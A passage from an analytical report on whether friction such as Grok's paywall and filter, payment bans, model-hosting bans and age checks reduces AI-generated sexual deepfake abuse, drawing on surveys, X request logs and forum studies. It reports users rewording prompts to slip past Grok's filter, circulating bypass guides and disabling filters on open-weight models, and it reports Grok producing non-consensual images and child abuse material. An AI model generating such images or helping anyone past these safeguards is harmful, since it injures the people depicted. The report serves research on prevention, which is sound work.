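Their sample gives a better indication of volume. Only 2.5% of its conversations included an image made by Grok, whereas at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's late-December sample asked for one. Requests don't always produce images, and the two teams collected posts differently, so the real drop could be much larger or smaller than tenfold. But image-making seems to have become a much smaller part of people's public use of Grok, and it had stayed that way for at least two months after the paywall.

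Some abuse still got past both the paywall and the filter. It continued throughout the five weeks, usually in a few percent of each day's image conversations, and peaked slightly above 6%. Repeat users made just over half of the abusive images, though most of the people responsible appeared only once. Only subscribers could make images through Grok's account, so these people had either paid or found a way around the paywall.

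Users also seem to have adapted to the wording of the filter. "Bikini" was one of the most prominent words in the prompts Bouchaud collected in December. In February and March, only 5.2% of the abusive conversations asked for swimwear, while 54% asked for some sexualised change of outfit, such as a bunny suit or latex. Users' tastes may have changed, but it looks as though the filter stopped the bikini requests X had named and many users asked for a different outfit instead. Criminologists would call this displacement by tactic, which users can do with the same tool by changing a few words.

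In June 2026, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own site, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported these findings from a Wired investigation. The same month, Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026) covered a report that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure is a poor measure of abuse because it includes sexual content that involves no real person.

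Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, writes that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in September that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material. None of these later reports gives a rate that researchers could compare with January's.

### "The monetisation of abuse"

Critics objected to the paywall whether or not it reduced the number of pictures. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, said it "represents the monetisation of abuse", because X would profit from people who paid to continue. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

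Pickering acknowledged that limiting the tool to subscribers might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability". For the public account, "marginally" seems to understate the reduction. Free users had been making 78% of the images, so even if a tenth of their output continued under new subscriptions, the total would have fallen by about 70%. Her description may be more accurate for Grok as a whole, since anyone could still use the app for free.

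X itself argued that the paywall would make users traceable. Rediff's *X blocks Grok from creating explicit images after complaints* (2026) reports that X, when it announced the filter, described the paywall as an extra layer of protection aimed at people who attempt abuse. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. Pickering added that tracing people offers little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction.

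According to Masnick and Bode (2026), in *grok*, police had arrested several people by July 2026 for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearing house for such reports. Masnick and Bode don't say whether payment details helped to identify anyone. If the fear of being identified did stop people in January, part of the paywall's effect came from deterrence, and a delay alone on an anonymous account would not reproduce that part.

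The complaint about profit is harder to answer. X gains a customer each time an abuser pays for the feature, which gives it a financial reason to keep the feature available. A compulsory wait that nobody could pay to skip would avoid this conflict of interest, but a company would have less reason to introduce one voluntarily because it would bring in no revenue.

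## How much image abuse is impulsive

In the earlier example with two groups of users, friction lowered total harm only if enough of that harm came from people who make one image on a whim. Nobody has measured that share directly. Surveys and interviews give some idea of why people make these images, and request logs and forum posts show how often they do it. But each source covers different people.

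### Impulsive, opportunistic and planned acts

How well an obstacle works depends on how the person came to make the image.

- An impulsive act comes from a feeling or an idea that would soon have passed. A day later the same person would no longer want the picture, so a long enough delay can prevent it.
- An opportunistic act comes from an easy chance. The person may be calm and would do the same tomorrow, but wouldn't search for a tool, pay for it or learn to use it. Extra effort can prevent this act even if waiting changes nobody's mood.
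- A planned act begins with the aim. The person decides to make the picture and then looks for a way to do it.

One act can fit more than one description, for example if someone notices an edit button during an argument.

The trial suggested earlier, with waits of different lengths, would help separate impulsive acts from planned ones. Adding a group that faces an extra step but no wait would help identify opportunistic acts. Without such a trial, researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as how soon the request followed a quarrel, whether the person had already searched or paid for a tool, how often they came back to the tool, and what they said about it afterwards.

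All of these signs can be misleading. A pupil who spends a week planning one fake of a teacher looks like a casual user in a log, and someone who acts on a new whim every Friday looks like a committed user.

### Surveys of people who admit it

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. About 8% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image of someone. Men and younger people were more likely to admit it.

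That 8% probably overstates how many people have made a fake nude with AI, because the question also covered threats, sharing and older editing software. Over 14% of the same respondents said someone had done one of these things to them. But in a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, only 2.2% said someone had generated an intimate image of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

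The most detailed figures on teenagers come from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. Only 2%, or 24 people, said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. The true figure may be higher, because Thorn recruited the under-18s through their parents or guardians, and some of these teenagers may not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

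In an earlier survey of 1,040 minors, Thorn (2024) reported that roughly one in ten knew of friends or classmates who had made such images of other children. The two results are compatible, even though this one seems to show a much bigger problem, because a whole year group can hear about one pupil who does this.

Thorn asked the 24 makers to describe their motives in their own words. A 15-year-old boy said he was curious what it would look like, an 18-year-old woman had accepted a dare, and a 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him. An 18-year-old man wrote that he was aroused and "WASN'T thinking straight", which closely matches Loewenstein's description of a hot state. Thorn didn't count how often each motive came up, so these answers show that some cases are impulsive but not how many.

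The makers found their tools easily. About 71% had learned of one through social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link someone sent them. Around 70% had downloaded an app from their phone's app store, though the sample had only 24 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about half to 85%. Still, many of these young people had at least searched for a tool or installed one before making a picture, so an obstacle that takes only a minute or two would probably not have stopped them.

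About 65% of those who made a picture also shared it, including 30% with people at their school and 26% with the person it showed, while 27% said they had never shared it. Victims rarely learn of pictures that the maker keeps private, so studies that start from known incidents will mostly miss this last group.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* suggests one reason many teenage cases may be opportunistic. Sexual fantasies about classmates are ordinary and usually stay private, but AI tools let a teenager turn one into a picture that others can see. A ten-minute wait won't remove a fantasy that existed long before the tool, but making the tool harder to find or use might keep the fantasy private.

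### Interviews with perpetrators

Flynn and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company found the perpetrators, eight men and two women aged 22 to 53, through its database. All 10 had both made and shared fake sexual images, and seven had also abused real intimate images, so for most of them the fake was not an isolated lapse.

Some described curiosity about what the technology could do. One said that "you just like get an idea in your head" and want to see the result. Others were surprised by how little work it took, and one had searched Google for a website and uploaded a photograph. This curiosity was most common among those over 35, who had grown up without such tools. Curiosity seems to be the motive most sensitive to friction, because the ease was part of the attraction.

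Revenge came up only in connection with partners, former partners and romantic rejection. After a break-up, one man made sexual fakes from his former partner's Facebook photographs. He set up false profiles in the former partner's name on three dating apps and let anyone who contacted him see the pictures. He said he had been very angry, but he took care to avoid photographs that could be traced to him. Another man sent fakes of a former partner to WhatsApp groups at their workplace, and to one that included her adult daughter. He said he had felt "out of control" and was surprised afterwards at how far he had gone.

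Both men were angry, but neither acted instantly. Setting up three profiles or choosing several groups takes time, and they stayed angry throughout, so a ten-minute delay would probably have changed nothing.

Images made as jokes can take planning too. One man made fake sexual pictures and videos of male friends for their stag parties, and had some of the images printed on T-shirts. Another interviewee said that friends had admired his skill and asked how he did it. A delay doesn't remove this reward, since the friends will be just as impressed the next day.

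Four of the victims said someone they had met online threatened to send fake images to their friends unless they paid. None of the ten perpetrators gave money as a motive. Professional blackmailers are unlikely to volunteer for a research interview, so the sample probably leaves out some of the most deliberate abuse.

People may also exaggerate how impulsive they were. Flynn and colleagues draw on a criminological theory that offenders protect their self-image by blaming forces beyond their control. A man who says he wasn't himself may be describing his state of mind accurately or making an excuse. With only ten people, the interviews can't show how often either is true.

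### One-off and repeat users on X

Request logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases of intimate imagery on X to 839 users, or 4.2% of the sampled users who had asked Grok for an image. Of the 839, 669 had one case each. The other 170 had at least two each and accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2%, including their first ones. The nine most active users alone accounted for about a fifth.

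| Users | Number of users | Cases | Share of cases | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case | 669 | 669 | 44% | 1 |
| Repeat users outside the top nine | 161 | 548 | 36% | 3.4 |
| Nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% | 34 |

If friction stopped only one-off users, it would prevent at most 669 of the 1,526 cases, or 43.8%. If it stopped 60% of the one-off users, the reduction would be about 26%. Some of the people it stopped might then make the image elsewhere, which would reduce the benefit further.

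In the earlier two-group example, friction left total harm unchanged if one-off users caused about 18% of it. If they caused 43.8%, friction would reduce total harm by about 20%, under the same invented assumptions about how each group responds.

The bound depends heavily on the 161 people in the middle of the table. Someone with three cases in five weeks may have acted on three separate whims, or may have asked for three versions of a picture in one evening. If friction stopped this group as well as the one-off users, it could prevent up to 80% of the cases. Fontana and colleagues don't report the time between each user's cases, which would help to show whether a repeat user is committed or made several pictures on one impulse.

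A generous daily cap might never affect the nine heaviest users, who each averaged about one sampled case a day, but suspending their accounts would have removed a fifth of the cases. Fontana and colleagues similarly suggest that targeted restrictions could reduce the problem without ending it.

The study began on 19 February 2026, almost six weeks after X introduced its paywall, so many casual users had probably already left. On a free tool, one-off users would probably account for more than 43.8% of the cases.

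Sampling has the opposite effect, because it makes repeat users look like one-off users. Suppose the sample included one in ten of Grok's conversations, and someone had made ten abusive images. If that person appeared in the sample, there would be about a 60% chance that they appeared only once. The logs are also organized by account rather than by person, and they exclude anything made on Grok's private app. The share of cases from true one-off users on X was therefore probably below 43.8% during those five weeks.

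Neither error has a known size, so 43.8% is best treated as a rough guide to one public tool behind a paywall.

### Requests and commissions on forums

Abuse looks more deliberate on the forums where people ask strangers for fake nudes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed one board of the anonymous forum 4chan for 41 days in early 2026. They identified 16,876 requests, about 75% for pictures of non-celebrities. A typical requester posted an ordinary photograph, described the picture they wanted and waited for someone with the right software to reply.

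Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of requests to a resulting picture. The share that got one is probably higher, because their method relied on recognising faces. Requesters had still accepted an uncertain wait that might produce nothing, so a ten-minute queue on a generator would seem short by comparison.

But posting a request takes little effort, and the person can do something else until a reply arrives. As with a queue that delivers the picture automatically, the person never has to decide again. Requests also peaked when the most prolific maker opened new threads. Cui and colleagues conclude that an active maker creates demand, which would mean that many requesters are opportunists who respond to an offer. However, some may have saved their requests until someone was likely to answer.

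The people who fulfil the requests are more clearly committed. Cui and colleagues found 61 named users who had each posted at least five fake sexual images or videos. Together they posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and one person posted 780. Some advertised private commissions, which usually cost money, and 17 gave others advice on hardware, prompts or training models. Some asked requesters for the target's name and their relationship to her before making anything. Since 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, other prolific makers could have gone unnoticed.

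Training a model to generate images of one person takes more preparation than typing a request into an image generator. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that it can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes of training and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone who does this has already accepted a longer delay than most companies would consider imposing. Downloading a model that someone else has trained takes less effort, so it is weaker evidence of commitment.

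The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined motives more closely in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), using 109,972 posts collected from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026. It found that people were motivated by sexual interest, status and money, but concluded that power and control were more fundamental. One person asked for pictures of a teacher to endanger her job. Another wanted to put a fake nude in a woman's group chat "while she's at the peak of her instability", which suggests careful timing.

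ISD based its conclusion on a close reading of posts and did not count how many requests had each motive. The word counts in its report can't show this either. Three common slurs against women appeared in at most 860 of 36,203 posts from 4chan, X and Bluesky, or 2.4%, and only 75 posts in the wider sample mentioned "my girlfriend" or "my ex" as the target. People can want to humiliate someone without using those words, so the share of requests with that motive could be much larger. The examples show that some people use these tools to control and degrade women, but not that most do.

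An act motivated by a desire for control can still be impulsive. A man with a lasting contempt for women may want to humiliate a particular woman because she has just disagreed with him in public, and Grok allowed users to do this in the same thread.

Forum studies also overrepresent committed users. Someone who makes one picture on a phone and feels ashamed is unlikely to join a forum devoted to the practice. These studies are good evidence that a committed group exists, but we can't reliably estimate from them what share of the people who make these images belong to it.

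### Planned acts and first acts

Effort can deter even people with a settled aim. People who request images on 4chan often want a picture of a particular person, yet many ask a stranger to make it instead of learning the software. One man told Flynn and colleagues that he had been tempted to post fakes of his former partner on pornography sites to damage her career, but had "just simply used the personal WhatsApp groups". He didn't explain the choice, but it fits the rational-choice account of crime.

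For planned abuse, the kind of friction matters more than the length of the wait. Payment, an identity check or a tool that takes an hour to learn may deter someone who would wait in a queue. That person may also settle for a less harmful act, since a fake sent to a group of 50 people can do less damage than one posted on a public site. But they may instead find a tool that removes the effort altogether.

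An impulsive first act can also lead to planned ones. Nudification sites encourage this by giving new users one to five free images and then charging for more, according to ISD. More than half of the visits to the ten most popular sites were direct, which usually means that people typed the address or used a bookmark. Many of these visitors had probably been there before, although direct visits also include some clicks on links in private messages.

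Other people may turn a newcomer into a regular maker. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 comments from a different part of 4chan, along with posts on Reddit, from June to November 2025. They linked users who teach and troubleshoot to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. The teaching may not have caused the change, since people who already meant to start would look for a teacher. Only 391 of the 4chan users posted under a name, so most newcomers are also hard to follow over time.

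If first acts do lead to later ones, friction could prevent more abuse than the 43.8% bound allows. In the X data, the 839 users had 687 more cases after their first recorded ones, or 45% of the total. If a wait made 60% of those users give up for good at their first attempt, and those who would have made many images were as likely to give up as the rest, it would prevent about 60% of all the cases.

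That assumption is optimistic, because some users' first recorded case was probably not their first abusive image, and those who went on to make dozens may have been the hardest to stop from the beginning. X could test the idea by adding a wait for a random half of new accounts and counting their abusive images over the following months. If the wait mostly prevents isolated images, the later totals from heavy users should be similar in both halves. If it also keeps people from forming a habit, the accounts that had to wait should include fewer heavy users.

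## Where people go when one tool blocks them, and the role of open-weight models

Someone who gives up on a slowed generator may drop the idea or open another tool. No study appears to have measured how often each happens after a delay on an image generator. Researchers have instead studied harsher changes: the closure of a large deepfake site, a ban on models of real people, and age-check laws that led pornography sites to turn visitors away. These changes affected very different users and caused different amounts of displacement.

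### After a deepfake site closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treat the two events as a single "compound" shock because they happened too close together to separate their effects.

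They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three sites that stayed open. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes, mostly of well-known people. Website B is an image-sharing site where users tag their own posts, for example as "AI-generated". The third is 4chan's board for adult requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86% were requests for fake sexual images, usually of a private person such as a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

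Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic controls, the method Powell applied to Wisconsin's gun law, to estimate what would have happened without the shock. For each section for fakes, they looked for a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections whose activity before 28 April closely matched that section's. Suppose the best mix is 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those two get 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the section for fakes should get about 800 without the shock. If it gets 1,100, the estimated effect is 300 extra posts.

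They then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as if the shock had hit that section instead. On Website A, the section for fakes broke from its earlier pattern more sharply than any of the 26 others, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. Only ten 4chan boards were suitable for this test, so the p-value for 4chan could not fall below 0.1.

| Section | Extra posts per week after the shock | Average posts per week over the whole study | p-value |
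|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | about 10,000 | 0.100 (lowest possible) |
| Website A, fakes | +737 | about 1,500 | 0.037 (lowest possible) |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | about 900 | 0.020 (lowest possible) |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | about 200 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | about 475 | 0.167 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. The increases look real, but people leaving MrDeepfakes can explain only part of them. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Website A also gained 111 newly active contributors a week, or about 2,550 over the 23 weeks, while only 1,880 people had ever posted pictures or videos on MrDeepfakes. However, the count of newly active contributors includes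 people who returned after a two-month break.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because Website A began to diverge from its synthetic version in mid-March, weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. Its users may have anticipated the American law, or reacted to a deadline that month under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so it was also recovering from the outage in the first weeks after the House vote. Better AI tools could also be a cause, because they would increase posts in sections for fakes without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

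The study is therefore good evidence that neither the law nor the closure reduced the posting of fakes on these sites. It is much weaker evidence about how many people moved, because anyone who used MrDeepfakes and then quit altogether would not appear in the data.

It is even weaker evidence about the effect of a ten-minute wait on a mainstream generator. MrDeepfakes disappeared entirely, and the law threatened people who published images, whereas a delay affects people while they are making them. The contributors had also already found a specialist site, and Website A required them to register before they could see its section for fakes. They are more like the committed users in the earlier two-group example than like someone who notices an edit button during an argument.

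The legal threat may also have seemed empty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were taking fakes down. Website A offered no formal way to request removal, and 4chan posts usually disappear before anyone can process a request.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai hosts adapted versions of open-weight image models, including small add-on files that let a model generate images of a particular person. By the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 models there with the tag "Celebrity". The tag was applied loosely, and one model showed someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. These models had nearly 15 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. The number of people who downloaded them was probably much smaller, since one person can download dozens of models.

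Supply depended heavily on a few people. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, while one person had shared 975.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned AI models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had already begun saving copies, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds.

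That is about a tenth of the number deleted, but use may have fallen by less than nine-tenths. Volunteers were still uploading copies when 404 Media counted them, and other copies may have stayed on private computers. People probably saved the most popular models first, so the surviving tenth could account for far more than a tenth of the images.

The ban did make the surviving models harder to find. The copies on Hugging Face had generic names, so a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them, and users had to go through a separate index. For people who knew about the index, the ban added friction but did not block access. Others may have assumed that the models were gone.

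In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites a year later and found 23,947 image models still advertised for uses that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict. One of the eight is an archive that indexes copies from elsewhere and publishes no content policy. It added most of its April 2025 models on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced stricter content rules and before Civitai banned models of real people.

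Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to post. It seems more likely that archivists copied the models in bulk. Every model the researchers found in the archive was a copy from another site, and the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so developers seem to have kept posting there.

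The archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, about 12% of the study's models listed there. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 997 depict real people, but only 935 models in the whole study do, or about 4%. They searched by keyword and counted only models that openly advertised a prohibited use, so they would have missed copies under generic names. Comparing the 935 with the 34,439 counted before the ban therefore doesn't show that the ban removed 97% of the supply.

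All these figures count files, and none shows whether people made fewer fake images after the ban.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Studies of age checks come closer to measuring what individual users do. Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of those states, while its two largest rivals ignored the laws.

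Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, compared browsing in states where Pornhub had shut down with browsing in states where it was still open. They used records from about 550,000 Americans who had agreed to install tracking software. The software recorded visits even when someone used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

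Before the restrictions, about half of the time people spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites went to sites that never complied. After the restrictions, 59% of the time people had spent on the sites that did comply stayed there, almost all of it probably through VPNs. Half of the rest moved to sites without restrictions, and people stopped spending the other half on pornography sites.

In the simple model, these results give a *q* of 0.59 and an *s* of 0.5. If an hour of viewing counts the same on any site, the restrictions cut the affected viewing to about 80% of its old level. This value of *s* is one of the few direct measurements of online displacement, but it applies to adults watching mostly legal material. They had free alternatives and, in most cases, no reason to feel ashamed or afraid of switching.

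Brown and colleagues found that nearly all the displaced time went to the two largest rivals, with no meaningful shift to obscure sites. If people who use image generators behave the same way, many who leave a slowed generator will try another well-known one, where a filter may refuse the request. But a single well-known generator without a filter could attract most of them, as Grok did.

People aged 18 to 24 cut a smaller share of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. The panel had no data on minors, the group most relevant to abuse in schools. It also missed private browsing and covered mainly desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones.

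Search data look less encouraging. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google data to study the same laws. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a major rival that ignored the law had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

The first two figures can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different starting totals, so they don't show that displacement was almost complete. Google also locates people by their IP address, so it may count a search made through a VPN as coming from another state. The browsing panel avoids both problems and shows that about a fifth of the affected viewing stopped.

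Britain introduced age checks nationwide in July 2025. Pornhub reported that its British visitors fell by 77%, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported that visits to pornography sites overall fell by almost a third in the first three months. The American laws reduced time on the leading sites by only about 10%.

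Wider coverage may explain part of the difference. By June 2026, 64 of Britain's 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026). This would fit the border effect in gun waiting periods, which seemed to have a larger effect when the nearest alternative also had a wait. However, the British figures may count people who switched to a VPN as having stopped, so the real difference is probably smaller.

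Ofcom also monitored the browsing of children aged 8 to 14. About 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. Most visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom calls the checks an effective deterrent, but notes that many children may have been moving quickly from site to site, looking for one without a check. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had come directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom tested such searches, a third of Google's first-page results and over half of Bing's led to sites without protections.

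### The alternatives, by effort

A person who wants a fake nude can't simply switch to a rival pornography site. The alternatives vary widely in how much effort and money they take, and in whether anyone can slow the person down.

| Alternative | Cost | Skill and equipment | Who could add friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another mainstream generator | Often free | Very little | The company, which usually has a filter too |
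| Nudification site or phone app | Often a few free images, then payment | Very little | The operator, app stores, search engines, payment firms |
| Telegram bot | Varies | A Telegram account | The operator, Telegram, payment firms |
| A stranger on a forum | Free, or a paid commission | A photograph and patience | The forum |
| An open-weight model on a commercial server | Usually paid | Some knowledge of models | The company that runs the server |
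| An open-weight model at home | Free once the user has the hardware | A powerful graphics card, installation and practice | Nobody, after the download |

Nudification sites are the easiest of these options for someone who wants an explicit picture. Gibson and colleagues found the sites they studied through charities' lists and ordinary Google searches, which led to articles ranking the "top" apps. Customers can pay by card or cryptocurrency, and subscriptions often unlock more features.

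Telegram bots are automated accounts that work in much the same way inside a messaging app. The user sends a photograph in a chat and gets a picture back, so someone who already uses Telegram doesn't need to visit a new site.

Kamachee and colleagues cite research by the analytics company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of these services had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Graphika also found 52 Telegram groups with at least a million users. Some visitors probably left without making anything, and the figures are three years old and predate Grok.

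The services come and go, which adds some friction. Gibson and colleagues began with 24 sites, and four had gone offline by the time the team collected data in July 2024. Regular users of a site that goes offline have to find a replacement, but newcomers see only the sites that are working that day.

### Why nobody can delay a downloaded model

An open-weight model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and whoever downloads it also chooses the software that runs it. A compulsory wait would be part of that software, so users could delete the wait or install a version without it.

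Safety filters have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that only 45 of the 1,141 full models they collected came with the standard filter, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off. They had looked for models advertised for prohibited uses, so the share that includes the filter is probably higher among ordinary models.

A developer can make abuse harder before releasing a model by leaving sexual images out of the training data. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms and got 128 results for version 2, compared with more than 179,000 for version 1. Anyone who wanted sexual images from version 2 had to train it further on sexual images, which takes far more work than switching off a filter.

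This kind of friction remains after users download the model, but many avoided it by choosing another model. Version 1 was still available, and Reddit users complained that version 2 was no good for sexual content. SDXL, which Stability AI released the following year, had at least 300,000 results in the same searches. Kamachee and colleagues think the company had resumed training on sexual material. They acknowledge that changes in design or taste could explain part of the pattern.

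Most people who use an open-weight model for abuse probably never download one. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers release models, a few sites host them, other people adapt them to make sexual images, and dozens of nudification services run the adapted models on images that customers upload. Those customers don't need to know which model they are using.

Some companies also run adapted models for anyone who pays. Wang and colleagues found that two such companies let customers use 3,930 of the models in their study without downloading them. Five of the 20 nudification sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold their best customers a direct connection to the system, which lets a buyer build another app that uses it. Shutting down one app may therefore leave the underlying service running. Several apps could stop working at once if the service itself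 were shut down.

In all these cases, the request passes through a server whose operator could add a delay. The technical obstacle to doing this exists only when people run models on their own machines. Nudification services don't slow abuse, mainly because they make money from it.

### Do open models make friction pointless?

Critics of friction can argue that slowing a mainstream generator only annoys honest users, because anyone who wants a fake nude can already get one without waiting. Kamachee and colleagues reject this "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, but their evidence comes mostly from the piracy research mentioned earlier. They don't measure how people who make abusive images respond to obstacles.

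The critics are right about committed users. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, and after the first installation each new image takes almost no effort. One skilled person can also supply many others, as the prolific makers on 4chan do.

Many people who want abusive images don't run open models themselves. The teenagers in Thorn's survey who made such images mostly used phone apps, and people on 4chan ask strangers to make them.

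The Grok episode is stronger evidence. Stable Diffusion had been available for more than three years by then, and nudification sites were easy to find. Yet most of the images in Grok's surge were probably additional, rather than replacements for images users would have made with those tools. Evidently, many people who had not looked for another tool were willing to make such an image when it took only a one-sentence prompt.

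A nudification site may still give casual users the capability of an open model within minutes. Their main obstacles are finding such a site, trusting it with a photograph and perhaps paying. A delay on a mainstream generator can prevent abuse by people who would rather wait than go to that trouble, or who would not want an explicit image anyway. It will do little to stop someone who already has a nudification site bookmarked.

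The age-check results allow a rough estimate of when displacement would cancel the benefit of friction. If half of the people who give up on a slowed generator went elsewhere, as happened with the blocked pornography sites, friction would still reduce harm unless each displaced image did more than twice as much harm as the original. It is unclear whether the harm would double, and that probably depends on how many of those images people share.

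### Friction further along the chain

Making nudification services harder to find, buy from or keep online would leave people with fewer easy alternatives when a mainstream tool slows them down. It would also affect people who never use mainstream tools. Companies and governments have tried to do this in several ways.

Pressure from payment processors produced the biggest change so far, Civitai's ban on models of real people. But Civitai survived, turning to cryptocurrency when it lost card payments in May 2025, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note. They also cite research in which sites and creators replaced lost income with fringe advertising networks or sales elsewhere. The loss of card payments may still deter casual customers, such as a teenager who has a bank card but doesn't know how to buy cryptocurrency, but it doesn't affect the fakes that 4chan users make for free.

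**Model hosting.** Removing a model from one site works poorly if another site accepts a copy. Hugging Face left some of the re-uploaded models online for nearly five months despite repeated requests, according to Kamachee and colleagues. But the copying depends on relatively few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, which a large company could review by hand. They recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of banned files, so that other hosts could recognise copies automatically even if someone renamed them, although altering a file would defeat an exact match.

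Thorn's survey suggests that app stores are an important route to nudification apps for teenagers, but no published study appears to have measured whether people make fewer images after a store removes these apps or just switch to a website. A useful test would track both downloads and web traffic for several months after a large removal.

**Search and advertising.** Graphika found that spam links to nudification services on online platforms rose by more than 2,000% during 2023. Blocking this promotion could prevent some abuse without displacing it, because people who never see an advert may never think of making an image. Search engines matter more for people who already have the idea. Ofcom says Google and Bing will work with it to make pornography sites that lack age checks harder to find, and the same methods might work for nudification sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro doubt that hiding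 sites achieves much, because dark-web markets have kept growing despite being hard to reach. But customers of those markets are unusually determined, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a curious 15-year-old would do.

**Domains and service providers.** Seizing a web address or persuading a provider to drop a site can close it overnight, as happened to MrDeepfakes. These measures are less effective against sites that have prepared for them. Website A has several mirror sites and registers its addresses through multiple companies, so losing one address would interrupt it only briefly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare the closure of MrDeepfakes with the 2018 closure of two large American sex advertising sites. Within months of the 2018 closures, advertisements on foreign sites increased. Seizures may still deter casual users who don't follow a site to its new address, but the studies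 of deepfake sites don't separate casual users from regular ones.

Legal pressure on the sites themselves has had better results in Britain. By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 pornography services, and 73% of those services had added age checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers up to £1.35 million each. Those businesses could comply and still sell legal pornography, whereas a nudification site that required proof of consent from the person pictured would lose most of its trade. Such a site has more reason to ignore the regulator or move abroad, so enforcement would probably have to rely more on blocking and payment bans.

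The order of these measures could affect the result. If mainstream generators add delays while nudification services still advertise freely and accept card payments, some impatient users will find those services and may keep using them. Acting against the services first would leave fewer easy alternatives when the delays begin.
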